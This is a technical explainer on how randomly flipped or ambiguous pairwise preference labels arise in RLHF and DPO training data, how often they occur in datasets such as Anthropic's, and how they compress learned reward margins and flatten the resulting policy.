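# Noisy preference labels in language-model alignment: how random flips in pairwise human feedback distort learned policies

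## What is a noisy preference label, and how does a model learn from pairs?

Preference training is one of the last stages in building a chat model. Developers take a language model that can already answer questions, show annotators two responses to the same prompt, and record which one each annotator picks. They then train the model to produce more responses like the picked ones. The prompt, the two responses and the recorded choice form a preference pair, in which the picked response is labeled "chosen" and the other "rejected". Some of these labels are wrong, and others are nearly random because the two responses are about equally good. Researchers tend to call both kinds noise.

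In one wrongly labeled pair from a public dataset by the AI company Anthropic, a user who wants date ideas says that board games sound great and asks for others. The chosen response praises board games and offers to help invent one for the couple. The rejected response suggests dancing, a trip to the beach, a long walk and cooking together. Yeh, Wang and colleagues (2024) re-read a sample of the dataset in *Challenges and Future Directions of Data-Centric AI Alignment* and classed this pair as a plain mistake. The user might have meant other board games or other activities, but the chosen response names neither.

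In one pair from the same dataset, a user asks for help with an outdoor running routine. One response asks what kind of running the user is interested in, and the other asks what kind of program the user is looking for. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, trained ten reward models (models that give each response a score) on the dataset and averaged the score difference between the chosen and the rejected response. The average was 0.0027 for the running pair and 9.16 for a pair in which one response refused to give out a singer's home address and the other supplied one. The running pair is ambiguous. Careful annotators would split on it, and an annotator can hardly label it wrongly because it has no right answer.

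### The Bradley–Terry model and the reward-model loss

To learn from pairs, a training method needs a rule that connects the quality of two responses to the label an annotator will give. The usual choice is the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 as a way to rank things from paired comparisons. It assumes that every response y to a prompt x has a reward r(x, y), a single number. The difference between the two rewards, r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂), is the reward margin Δ, and the probability that the annotator prefers y₁ is

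P(y₁ preferred) = exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)) = σ(Δ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. A margin of 0 gives 50%, a margin of 1 gives 73%, 2 gives 88% and 3 gives 95%. The predictions depend only on the margin, so adding ten points to every response to a prompt doesn't change them.

In practice nobody knows the rewards, so developers train a reward model to estimate them. For each pair they compute the margin as the score of the chosen response minus the score of the rejected one, and they adjust the model to reduce the loss

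−log σ(Δ).

Minimizing this loss makes the recorded labels as probable as possible under the Bradley–Terry model. The loss is 0.69 if the reward model scores both responses equally, 0.31 if it scores the chosen response one point higher, and 1.31 if it scores the chosen response one point lower.

Suppose many annotators compare responses A and B, and a share q of them pick A. If Δ is A's margin over B, the average loss is −q log σ(Δ) − (1 − q) log σ(−Δ). Its slope with respect to Δ is σ(Δ) − q, so the loss is lowest where σ(Δ) = q. If 73% pick A, the best margin is about 1, and the 27% who pick B keep it from being larger. If every label favoured A, a larger margin would always lower the loss, and the best margin would be infinite.

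### From rewards to a policy

The language model itself comes in as a policy, meaning a probability distribution π(y|x) over the responses to a prompt. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first fit the reward model and then train the policy to score well on it. They also keep the policy near its starting point, the reference policy π_ref, because the reward model's scores are only reliable for text that resembles its training data. The two aims together give the objective

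maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The first term is the average reward of the policy's responses. The second, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, is the average of log(π/π_ref) over those responses. It is zero when the two policies are the same and grows as they become more different. The setting β determines how strongly the objective penalizes moving away from π_ref.

This problem has an exact solution, which Lambert, in *Lecture 6*, of his course on RLHF, derives step by step. Divide the objective by −β and it becomes a minimisation: make the average of log[π / (π_ref · exp(r/β))] as small as possible. The denominator is the reference policy with each response weighted up according to its reward. Summed over all responses it does not come to 1, so divide it by its own sum, Z(x), to get a proper distribution. What remains is the KL divergence between π and that distribution, plus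 a term that does not depend on π. A KL divergence is never negative and reaches zero only when the two distributions match. The best policy is therefore

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

When β is very large, the policy stays very close to the reference policy. As β shrinks towards zero, all the probability moves to the response with the highest reward.

Nobody can compute Z(x) for a real language model, since it sums over every possible response. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way around it. Solving the formula for the reward gives

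r(x, y) = β log[π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x).

Both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, so they share the same Z(x), and it cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. The margin then depends only on the policy and the reference policy. Putting that margin into the reward-model loss gives the loss for direct preference optimisation (DPO), where y_w is the chosen response and y_l the rejected one:

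−log σ( β log[π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)] − β log[π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)] ).

The DPO loss is still −log σ(Δ), but Δ is computed from the policy's own log-probabilities instead of a reward model's scores. DPO therefore needs no separate reward model or reinforcement learning. A wrong label also affects the policy directly, whereas in RLHF it affects the policy through the reward model.

DPO is no longer the main method at the largest AI companies. Lambert writes that it can produce a good model but not the best one. He lists Olmo 3 and Nvidia's Nemotron 3, both from late 2025, among the models whose developers still used DPO or a variant. In most modern DPO training, he writes, a strong AI model supplies the labels. The mathematics is the same whether the labels come from people or a model. Much of the research on noisy labels uses DPO because it takes little compute and is easy to analyse.

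### One pair in numbers

Suppose a toy model can give only two responses, A and B, and gives each half the time before preference training. If A's true reward is one point higher than B's and β is 0.5, then by the formula for π*, the best policy multiplies the odds of A by exp(1/0.5), or about 7.4, so it gives A 88% of the time.

DPO reaches the same result from the labels alone. Training starts with the policy equal to the reference, so the margin Δ is 0 and the loss on any label is 0.69. Training on a label raises the log-probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one. Rafailov and colleagues show that the size of this update is proportional to σ(−Δ), so it is larger when the policy currently ranks the pair in the opposite order to the label.

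Annotators who follow the Bradley–Terry model pick A 73% of the time, so training at first moves the policy towards A. Once the policy gives A 88% of the time, its margin is 0.5 × log(0.88/0.12), or about 1. Each label for A then pushes with weight 0.27 and each label for B with weight 0.73. Since 73% of the labels are for A and 27% are for B, the pushes cancel and training settles. The labels for B do no harm here, because without them the policy would go past its optimum.

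A smaller β makes the policy far more extreme. With β at 0.1, the second-lowest value that Rafailov and colleagues tried in their film-review experiments, the same one-point margin multiplies the odds of A by about 22,000. The model then almost always produces A rather than the other response, even though 27% of annotators would prefer the other response.

### Win rate

Researchers usually measure the finished policy by its win rate, the share of prompts on which a judge prefers its response to a baseline's. Rafailov and colleagues had GPT-4 compare each policy's summaries of Reddit posts with human-written ones. DPO won about 61% of the time, and RLHF with a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm won 57%.

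Win rates from different papers are hard to compare because the baselines differ. *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024) compares the trained model with the same model before preference training, so a 50% win rate means the training brought no improvement. *PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) uses a model trained with ordinary DPO as its baseline, so 50% means the method did as well as DPO.

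### The random flip model

The simplest account of wrong labels is that some of them get reversed by accident. In the random flip model, each annotator has a preference, and with probability ε the recorded label is the reverse of it. Each reversal is independent of the others and of everything in the pair. A reversed label is a flip, and ε is the flip rate. If annotators' preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that the recorded label favours y₁ is

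(1 − ε) · σ(Δ) + ε · σ(−Δ).

In this noise model, the flip probability ε is below one half. At one half, the labels would carry no information, and above it, reversing every label would improve the data.

The idea comes from classification, the task of sorting items into categories. In *Learning with Noisy Labels* (2013), Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues studied how a program can learn to sort items into two classes when random errors have flipped some of the labels. They let the flip probability depend on the class, so that, for example, spam could be mislabeled as ordinary mail more often than the reverse. Preference pairs have no such classes because the order of the two responses is arbitrary, so a single flip rate ε is the natural choice.

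In *Provably Robust DPO*, Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024) applied the flip model to DPO and proved the first guarantees for that setting. Their analysis assumes that the developer knows ε, which nobody does in practice, so they suggest trying several values and keeping the one that works best on held-out data.

The model's weak point is its independence assumption, which gives the date-ideas pair and the running pair the same chance of a flip, and a tired annotator the same chance as a fresh one. In *When Human Preferences Flip*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026) call it ungrounded to assume that errors are unrelated to content, and they let the flip probability vary from pair to pair. They still use two steps, in which the annotator first forms a preference according to Bradley–Terry, and then something outside that preference, such as distraction or deliberate tampering, may reverse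 the label.

### Flips, chance and disagreement between people

That two-step picture makes it possible to separate three things that papers often put together under "noise".

The label on the date-ideas pair is most likely a flip, because hardly anyone reading carefully would prefer the answer that suggested no ideas.

Labels can vary by chance even when annotators make no errors. Under Bradley–Terry, an annotator who favours A by one point still picks B in 27% of comparisons. On an ambiguous pair like the running example, the annotator picks B close to half the time. People do seem to vary in this way. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) compares the ratings that the same annotator gave to similar prompts, and finds that inconsistency is routine for the typical annotator rather than confined to a small group of careless people. Some of that variation may reflect real differences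 between the prompts, since they were not identical.

People can also disagree about a pair without either of them making a mistake. Yeh and colleagues give the example of a user who wants more things to do in San Diego. The chosen response offers Legoland and the zoo, and the rejected one offers shopping and craft beer. A parent and a beer enthusiast could confidently label this pair in opposite ways, and each could give the same label again a week later. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore warns that preference data are not ground truth in the way that labels in a mathematical dataset are. A single reward per response cannot represent both people, and the flip model does not cover what training does with groups who hold opposite preferences.

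Some newer methods make part of this distinction during training. Cho and colleagues' method treats each recorded pair as clean, flipped or tied. It reinforces the label on a clean pair, reverses it on a flipped pair, and discourages a large margin in either direction on a tied pair. An older method that allows only "right" and "wrong" labels has to treat the pair in our running example as one or the other.

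### Why a reported noise rate is usually not ε

Most published noise rates are disagreement rates, meaning the fraction of labels that don't match some standard, such as an expert's choice or the ranking of a trusted reward model. If the standard is the true reward ordering and every pair has the same margin Δ, the disagreement rate is ε + (1 − 2ε) · σ(−Δ). The table gives this rate for several margins.

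| Reward margin Δ | Labels against the reward ordering, no flips | The same, with 10% flips | Flip rate needed for a 30% disagreement rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 37.8% | 40.2% | none: already above 30% |
| 1 | 26.9% | 31.5% | 6.7% |
| 2 | 11.9% | 19.5% | 23.7% |
| 3 | 4.7% | 13.8% | 27.9% |
| infinite (certain preference) | 0% | 10% | 30% |

A 30% disagreement rate can therefore come from a flip rate of 7% or 28%, depending on how far apart the responses are. With margins of 0.5, annotators would disagree with the expert more than 30% of the time even without flips. Errors in the expert's labels make the rate harder still to interpret, since a mismatch may be the expert's mistake.

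Chance alone can make many labels differ from those a noiseless annotator would give. In one test, *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) draws 300,000 simulated labels from a Bradley–Terry model without adding any flips, and 33.6% of them differ in this way.

In a second case, Gao and colleagues used a large reward model as their gold standard and, in one set-up, drew labels with probability σ(Δ/γ), where a larger γ makes the labels more random. At γ = 1 this is the Bradley–Terry model. On Reddit summaries, they report disagreement rates of 20% at γ = 0.9 and 25% at γ = 1.25. On Anthropic's dialogues, the rates are 25% at γ = 0.75 and 30% at γ = 1.06. So at γ = 1, again without any flips, the disagreement rate would be a little over 20% on the summaries and a little under 30% on the dialogues. These estimates treat the gold model's scores as Bradley–Terry rewards without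 rescaling them, and a different scale would change the results.

The same paper is a common source for the claim that 20–40% of preference pairs are noisy, which is a similar range. Some of that noise may be the variation that DPO's model of annotators predicts.

### Two conventions about the true preference

Papers define a clean label differently, which is easy to miss because their notation looks the same. *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) starts from the Bradley–Terry model but then, "following standard practice", sets the probability of the true preference to 1. Gao and colleagues likewise count a dataset as free of noise only if the chosen response has the higher gold reward in every pair. Under this convention, every label that contradicts the reward ordering is an error. The disagreement rate and the flip rate are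 then the same, provided the standard that labels are compared with is right, so Wang and colleagues are consistent in quoting the 20–40% figure as a noise rate.

Ray Chowdhury et al. and Xu et al. treat the Bradley–Terry probabilities as true and add label flips on top. The simulations in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) do the same, drawing clean labels from a Bradley–Terry model and then reversing some of them. Setting ε to a 30% disagreement rate in these formulas therefore counts the chance variation in Bradley–Terry labels twice.

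If 10% of the labels on the earlier pair with a margin of 1 are flips, the recorded labels favour A 68.5% of the time. Someone who assumes that true preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, and knows that the flip rate ε is 10%, can infer a true preference for A of 73% and a margin of 1. But the same labels also fit a true preference of 100%, with an infinite margin and a flip rate of 31.5%, which is what someone who assumes the true preference is certain would infer. Collecting more labels on this pair cannot settle which of them is right, so the value of ε has to come from other pairs or from an assumption.

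## How do wrong and ambiguous pairs get into the data, and how many are there?

To create a preference pair, someone samples two responses to a prompt, writes instructions for the annotators and decides which answers they can give. A person or an AI model then chooses between the two responses. Errors can enter at each of these steps, including those before annotation begins.

### From two responses to one label

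Developers often sample both responses from the same model, so the two can be very alike. Gao and colleagues, for instance, drew eight responses to each prompt from one model and paired them at random. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an OpenAI study of models that summarize Reddit posts, reports how often the researchers agreed with one another when they compared summaries themselves. They agreed about 80% of the time when one summary came from a baseline model and the other from a person, but only about 65% of the time when both came from a single model sampled with a lot of randomness.

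Sometimes both responses are bad. In one pair from Anthropic's dataset, a user asks which breed of dog is the smallest. In the chosen response the assistant says it doesn't know, and in the rejected one it asks whether the user has a specific type of dog in mind. Neither is useful, and an annotator who has to prefer one will choose for a trivial reason.

Vague guidelines also lead to inconsistent labels. Anthropic let its annotators decide what "helpful" and "harmless" meant, and one annotator may want a direct answer where another prefers a clarifying question. Annotators who share a criterion can still apply it more or less strictly. *Unmasking and Improving Data Credibility* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes this for harmful posts on Twitter, where some annotators mark only posts with openly offensive words and others also mark milder trolling. One person's standard can also drift,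 which *Deep Reinforcement Learning* lists among the common sources of error in preference data.

Anthropic's annotators also had no way to record a tie. When researchers do allow ties, people use them often. In *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023), annotators compared responses from the small model Alpaca-7B and marked 31% of the pairs "equal". Without that option, each of those ties would have been recorded as a preference, indistinguishable from a confident one.

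*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) also attributes wrong labels to annotators' fatigue, inattention and lack of expertise. Lack of expertise is hard to fix by asking people to slow down, because an annotator who doesn't know the subject can't see the mistake. Song, Watson and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order In-Context Shapley*, examined HelpSteer2, where people rate responses for helpfulness from 0 to 4. Their AI judge found invented citations and wrong calendar dates among the top-rated responses. They suggest that raters favour fluent, well-formatted text even when its content is false.

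AI annotators make errors too. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) tested three AI judges by having them compare two GPT-3.5 answers to the same question, then compare them again with the order swapped. GPT-4 gave the same verdict both times in 65% of cases, GPT-3.5 in 46% and Claude-v1, an early Anthropic model, in 24%. The test was hard, since people could not always have told the answers apart either. On mathematics questions, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials, and in 3 of 20 when the prompt included a reference solution.

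All three judges are long out of date, but the test shows how an AI judge can produce nearly random label flips. If a judge favours whichever answer comes first and the developer shuffles the order, its labels on close pairs are effectively random. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) used Google's PaLM 2 as the annotator in *RLAIF vs. RLHF* and dealt with this by asking it about every pair in both orders and averaging the results. Neither shuffling nor averaging corrects a bias towards longer answers, because the judge favours the longer answer in either order.

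### Six sources of error in Anthropic's dataset

Yeh, Tao and colleagues (2024) tried to find out which of these causes matter most in Anthropic's dataset. Their paper, *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?*, is the first version of *Challenges and Future Directions of Data-Centric AI Alignment*, the source of the date-ideas pair.

They began with a committee of eight reward models that had done well on RewardBench, a public test for such models. Each model scored both responses in every pair, and a model agreed with the human label if it gave the chosen response the higher score. All eight agreed with 37.1% of the labels. Between four and seven agreed with another 37.2%, which the paper calls "high agreement" although this group includes even splits. One to three agreed with 18.7%, and none agreed with 7.1%. All eight agreed with only 22% of the labels on harmlessness,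 compared with 42% on helpfulness.

Many labels in the no-agreement group are hard to defend, although a unanimous committee can still be wrong. For example, one user asks what to buy a dog for Christmas. The chosen response recommends talking to the dog and letting it explain what it needs, while the rejected one recommends a dog bed, a pillow or some toys.

To see what had gone wrong, the team took 40 pairs from each of the four groups and had three members of its lab relabel all 160. For each pair, these annotators chose one of four answers (the chosen response was better, the rejected response was better, both were good, or both were bad) and gave their reasons. The team then sorted the unreliable pairs by six sources of unreliability. The table gives the shares for three kinds of pair: those where no reward model agreed with the original label and most of the new annotators reversed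 it, those that most annotators called "both are bad", and those from groups where the annotators often disagreed.

| Source of unreliability | No reward model agreed, label reversed | "Both are bad" | Annotators disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mislabelling | 64% | 0% | 2% |
| Highly subjective query | 6% | 0% | 28% |
| Different criteria | 6% | 25% | 29% |
| Different thresholds | 6% | 0% | 37% |
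| Harmful suggestions in both responses | 9% | 39% | 0% |
| Misinformation or irrelevance in both | 9% | 36% | 4% |

Plain mistakes are the main cause in the first column and are rare in the last. Differences in taste, criteria or thresholds explained 94% of the cases where annotators disagreed with one another. So a disagreement between two people is weak evidence that either made a mistake, but a label that all eight models contradict is suspect.

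The study's percentages describe a small sample of 160 pairs, not the whole dataset. The later version of the paper reports that annotators preferred the rejected response in 25% of these pairs and called both responses bad in another 25%. The no-agreement group supplied a quarter of the sample but makes up only 7.1% of the dataset, so the first figure is probably too high for the dataset as a whole. Even if the annotators would have reversed every label in that group, and 64% of those labels were plain mistakes, the group's mistakes would make up roughly 4.5% of the dataset. Mistakes in the other three groups would add to this.

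### Ratings and rankings

An annotator can rate two responses separately or compare them directly, and the results often don't match. Bansal and colleagues collected both kinds of feedback on the same responses, from people and from GPT-3.5. They converted the ratings, which were on a scale from 1 to 7, into preferences by checking which response was rated higher. The two methods gave different results in close to 60% of comparisons, both for people and for GPT-3.5.

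That number makes the problem sound worse than it is. Most of the mismatches involve a tie, as when two responses both get a 5 and the annotator still prefers one of them in a direct comparison. These are the shares across 500 human comparisons and 42,000 by GPT-3.5:

| Ratings compared with rankings | People | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Same result | 40.6% | 42.0% |
| A tie in one and a winner in the other | 45.0% | 49.1% |
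| Opposite winners | 14.2% | 8.9% |

Where both methods produced a winner, the winners still differed in 34% of the human comparisons and 38% of GPT-3.5's. Bansal and colleagues found that the contradictory pairs were closer in quality than the consistent ones, and that annotators attended to different things in each format. They also mention "the annotators responsible for rankings", so some of the human contradictions may be disagreements between different people. That can't explain GPT-3.5's contradictions, because it gave both kinds of feedback itself.

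This is an early result from a weak model and a small group of people, and later evidence is mixed. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4's scores for single answers matched its pairwise verdicts well. Human scores look less stable. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* reports large inconsistencies in 136 of 683 cases (20%) in PRISM, a dataset of human preference scores. Song and colleagues matched each of 70 top-rated HelpSteer2 responses that their method had flagged with a similar response that had a very low rating. An AI judge concluded that both responses had the same flaw in 18 of the 70 pairs, compared with 4 of 70 in a random comparison group. Developers therefore need to check ratings before converting them into preference pairs.

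### Where the "20–40%" figure comes from

The 20–40% figure for noisy preference pairs comes from a table that Gao and colleagues compiled from earlier work, with entries from 15% to over 41%. Most of the entries don't measure disagreement with a ground truth, such as an expert's choice, though Gao and colleagues present them that way.

Gao and colleagues describe the one entry for human annotators, 19–37%, as the noise rate of crowd workers. The figure comes from expert votes in Zheng and colleagues' MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions for chatbots. It measures how often two experts disagreed, with neither's vote treated as correct. The lower number leaves out ties and the upper one includes them, which raises disagreement almost automatically because it gives people a third answer to differ over. The effect can be large. In *RRHF* (2023), which tested a training method on Anthropic's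 prompts, crowd workers gave different labels to 42% of shared pairs but preferred opposite responses in only 16%, though the sample was only 30 pairs.

The entries for AI judges and reward models compare them with human labels, so human mistakes count against the model. The figures also depend on which pairs were tested. The 22% for PaLM 2 on Reddit summaries comes from Lee and colleagues, who first removed every pair on which the human annotator was not highly confident. The entries for Meta's chat data, which reach 41% for GPT-4, come from *Llama 2* (2023). Meta's test pairs included many close ones, including a category called "negligibly better / unsure", and its reward models became less accurate as the two responses became more similar. The gap between 22% and 41% probably reflects the difficulty of the pairs at least as much as the quality of the judges.

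The table below puts these entries together with other published figures.

| Labels from | Data | Disagreement | Compared with | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | Reddit summaries | 27% | other annotators | *Learning to summarize from human feedback* |
| People | MT-Bench | 19% without ties, 37% with | another person | Zheng and colleagues |
| People | Alpaca-7B responses | 37%, a tie counting half | majority of three other people | Bansal and colleagues |
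| People | Responses to Anthropic's prompts | 42% with ties, 16% opposite | another crowd worker | *RRHF* |
| GPT-4 | MT-Bench | 15% without ties, 34% with | human votes | Zheng and colleagues |
| PaLM 2 | Reddit summaries | 22% | confident human labels | Lee and colleagues |
| PaLM 2 | Anthropic's dataset | about 28–30% | original human labels | Lee and colleagues |
| GPT-4 | Meta's chat data | over 41% | Meta's annotators | *Llama 2* |
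| Reward models | Meta's chat data | 36–37% | Meta's annotators | *Llama 2* |
| Reward models | Reddit summaries | 21–27% | human labels | Gao and colleagues |

None of these rows compares labels with a verified right answer. GPT-4 disagreed with people on MT-Bench slightly less often than people disagreed with each other. Lee and colleagues trained one policy on PaLM 2's labels and another on human labels, and human evaluators preferred each about equally often on summaries and helpful dialogue. If the mismatches had mostly been PaLM 2's mistakes, the policy trained on its labels should have been worse.

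### What agreement implies about errors

With some assumptions, an agreement rate does give an error rate. Suppose every pair has one right answer and two annotators each get it wrong with probability ε, independently of one another. They agree if both are right or both are wrong, so the agreement rate is

a = (1 − ε)² + ε².

Rearranging gives (1 − 2ε)² = 2a − 1, and therefore

ε = (1 − √(2a − 1)) / 2.

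The annotators in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* agreed 73% of the time, with a margin of error of three points, which implies that each was wrong about 16% of the time. The 81% agreement on MT-Bench without ties implies an error rate of about 11%. The error rate is lower than the disagreement rate because either annotator's mistake can cause a disagreement. With only two possible answers, 63% agreement would imply an error rate of about 25%, but the formula doesn't apply to MT-Bench's 63% or the similar figure from Bansal and colleagues because both allow ties.

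The same reasoning applies when a model is compared with people. If people err at rate ε₁ and the model at rate ε₂, they disagree with probability ε₁ + ε₂ − 2ε₁ε₂. On Reddit summaries, the best reward model in Gao and colleagues' table disagreed with human labels 21% of the time. If the people were wrong 16% of the time, the reward model was wrong about 8%. This assumes that their mistakes are unrelated, which is doubtful for a reward model that has learned from human labels.

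The assumption that all pairs are equally difficult fails most visibly. In the OpenAI study, agreement ranged from about 65% for the least skilled annotators on the hardest comparisons to about 85% for the most skilled on the easiest. If 46% of pairs were so clear that everyone got them right and the other 54% were coin-tosses, two annotators would agree on all of the first group and half of the second, which again comes to 73%. But the average chance of missing the "right" answer would be 27%, compared with the 16% the formula gives. In general, if difficulty varies, the formula's error rate is too low.

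The coin-toss pairs in that example are ambiguous, though, so nobody has made a mistake and the flip rate is zero. Annotators who follow the Bradley–Terry model can also produce 73% agreement without flips, for example when every pair has a reward margin of 1.65. The 16% is best read as a mixture of flips and ordinary variation.

Agreement can make labels look more accurate than they are when annotators' errors are not independent, as when two annotators both fall for the same confident but false answer. Discussion can also raise agreement. When the OpenAI researchers discussed comparisons with each other, their agreement rose to about 95%. Some of their earlier disagreements must have come from oversights or unclear criteria that discussion could fix, although some researchers may simply have given way.

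### Recent audits of open datasets

Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *When Data is the Algorithm*, checked five open datasets that developers use for DPO by having a reward model score both responses in every pair. In four of the datasets (TuluDPO, ORPO, UltraFeedback and HelpSteer), the model scored the chosen response higher in only 70–80% of pairs, and a second reward model led to similar conclusions. The chosen response scored higher more often in the fifth dataset, which contains only code, perhaps because a syntax error or a missing feature is easier to spot. UltraFeedback derives its preference labels from GPT-4's ratings, and HelpSteer derives them from average scores.

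Pan and colleagues report far lower rates for two of the same datasets. They used Cleanlab, a program that flags examples when a trained classifier gives the recorded label a low probability. It flagged 3.6% of HelpSteer and 6.1% of UltraFeedback. On other datasets, the share flagged ranged from 1.4% (PKU-SafeRLHF) to 48% (Stanford Human Preferences), and it was 39% for Anthropic's dataset.

The last two numbers are hard to interpret because Pan and colleagues seem to have treated each response as a separate example. They list 321,600 samples for Anthropic's dataset, exactly twice its 160,800 training pairs. But "chosen" only means that a response beat one alternative. A mediocre response can be the better one in its own pair and still be worse than a rejected response to another prompt. A program that looks at single responses may flag it even though the label on the pair is correct.

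Song and colleagues audited the preference pairs in Anthropic's training data. For each pair, they measured how a language model's confidence in the recorded label changed when the prompt also contained a similar labelled pair. They flagged the 5.3% of pairs with the most extreme changes. They then showed Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro each flagged pair with the neighbour that most contradicted it, and asked whether either label was wrong. Gemini classified 32.4% of the flagged pairs as mislabelled, compared with 14.9% of a random sample.

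With these audits, there are at least six different figures for one dataset:

| What was counted in Anthropic's dataset | Share |
|---|---|
| Pairs where none of eight reward models agrees with the label | 7.1% |
| Random training pairs that Gemini 3.1 Pro faults | 14.9% |
| Pairs where at most three of eight reward models agree | 25.8% |
| Pairs where PaLM 2 picks the rejected response | about 28–30% |
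| Test pairs where three newer models pick the rejected response | about 37% |
| Single responses that Cleanlab flags | 39.0% |

The low estimates count a label as wrong only when there is strong evidence against it, while the high ones mostly count any label that a model disagrees with, which will happen about half the time on ambiguous pairs. A reasonable guess is that 5% to 15% of pairs have clearly wrong labels, and that much of the remaining disagreement is over pairs on which careful people would be divided.

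Even the 14.9% depends on the judge. On the test data, Gemini confirmed 191 errors. Song and colleagues then gave the same pairs to Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4.8, and all three judges agreed on only 48% of them. At least two judges confirmed 118 errors, and all three confirmed 38. The judges differed mainly in how readily they called a label wrong.

AI judges do better when the question is narrower. In *PRBench* (2025), judges read answers to professional questions and marked whether each item on an expert's checklist was present. The paper measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Two human experts reached 0.59 with each other, and OpenAI's o4-mini and GPT-4.1 both reached 0.60 with the experts. A checklist item usually has a right answer, unlike an ambiguous pair, which has none however strong the judge is.

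## What do random flips do to the reward and policy, even with unlimited data?

If 5% to 15% of the labels are plainly wrong, collecting more labels can still show which of two responses is better, but not how much better. The majority picks the better response at any flip rate below one half, but flips make that majority look narrower than it is. Preference training turns the size of the majority into a reward margin, and the margin into odds for the policy, so both stay wrong even with unlimited labels.

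Suppose we have unlimited labels, so there is no ordinary sampling error. Suppose also that each label has the same probability ε of being flipped, that annotators' true preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, and that the reward model is flexible enough to learn any reward.

### How flips shrink a reward margin

Take one pair by itself, with a true margin of Δ in favour of response A. Because σ(−Δ) equals 1 − σ(Δ), the flip model's formula for the share of recorded labels that favour A simplifies to

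ε + (1 − 2ε) · σ(Δ).

A's recorded share of wins can't rise above 1 − ε, however good A is. At a flip rate of 20%, a response that truly wins 98% of its comparisons appears to win 79%.

Training settles on the margin that predicts the recorded share. Call it Δ̃, so that σ(Δ̃) = ε + (1 − 2ε) · σ(Δ). The relation becomes simpler with the hyperbolic tangent, an S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to 1, because σ(z) = ½ + ½ tanh(z/2). Substituting this on both sides gives

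½ + ½ tanh(Δ̃/2) = ε + (1 − 2ε) · [½ + ½ tanh(Δ/2)].

The constants on the right add up to ½ and cancel the ½ on the left, which leaves

tanh(Δ̃/2) = (1 − 2ε) · tanh(Δ/2).

*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* uses the same form but replaces the common 1 − ε with a separate reliability for each label. Wang and colleagues show that the relation between true and recorded preferences is the same for a reward model and for DPO.

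The factor 1 − 2ε is positive, so the learned margin keeps its sign and the better response still scores higher. The factor is also below 1, so the margin shrinks. Since tanh(Δ/2) is always below 1, the learned margin stays below log((1 − ε)/ε), however large the true margin is.

| True margin | Learned, 5% flips | 10% flips | 20% flips | 30% flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
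| 1 | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.57 | 0.37 |
| 2 | 1.68 | 1.42 | 0.99 | 0.63 |
| 4 | 2.65 | 2.05 | 1.32 | 0.81 |
| 8 | 2.94 | 2.19 | 1.39 | 0.85 |
| Ceiling | 2.94 | 2.20 | 1.39 | 0.85 |

Random flips multiply small margins by roughly 1 − 2ε, where ε is the flip rate, so at 20% flips they keep about 60% of their size. As the true margin grows, the learned margin levels off near a ceiling. At the same flip rate, doubling the true margin from 4 to 8 raises the learned margin by less than 0.1.

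Flips therefore compress the largest differences most. Suppose a clear explanation has a true margin of 1 over a slightly less clear one, and a safe answer has a true margin of 8 over a dangerous one. If 20% of labels are flipped, the learned margins are 0.57 and 1.39, so the second is only about two and a half times the first instead of eight times.

Real reward models can exceed the ceiling. The refusal to give out a singer's home address had an average margin of 9.16. A ceiling that high would require a flip rate of about one in ten thousand, far below any estimate for Anthropic's dataset. But that dataset has only one label per pair, so when the label favors the refusal, there is no opposing label to limit the margin. The formula applies when a model has to match the average of many labels, on one pair or on pairs so similar that it treats them alike.

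### What happens to the policy

Suppose a prompt has three responses with true rewards of 4, 2 and 0. The reference policy gives each a probability of one third, β is 1, and annotators compare all three pairs equally often. With clean labels, the best policy weights the responses by e⁴, e² and 1, so it gives the best response a probability of 87%.

When 20% of labels are flipped, annotators appear to prefer the best response to the middle one 72.8% of the time, and the middle to the worst equally often. They appear to prefer the best to the worst 78.9% of the time. On its own, each 72.8% share corresponds to a reward margin of 0.99, and the 78.9% share to a margin of 1.32. No three rewards can have all these margins, because the first two would put the best response 1.97 above the worst, not 1.32. Training finds the closest fit, which spaces neighboring rewards 0.79 apart.

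| Flip rate | Learned gap between neighbours | Best response | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.00 | 86.7% | 11.7% | 1.6% |
| 5% | 1.53 | 79.1% | 17.2% | 3.7% |
| 10% | 1.21 | 72.2% | 21.4% | 6.4% |
| 20% | 0.79 | 60.3% | 27.3% | 12.4% |

The responses are in the right order in every row, but at 20% flips the worst one comes up about one time in eight instead of one in sixty. If that response is dangerous, its share may matter more than the share of the best one. The average true reward is 2 under the reference policy, 3.70 after clean training and 2.96 after training with 20% flips, so the flips remove a little under half of the improvement.

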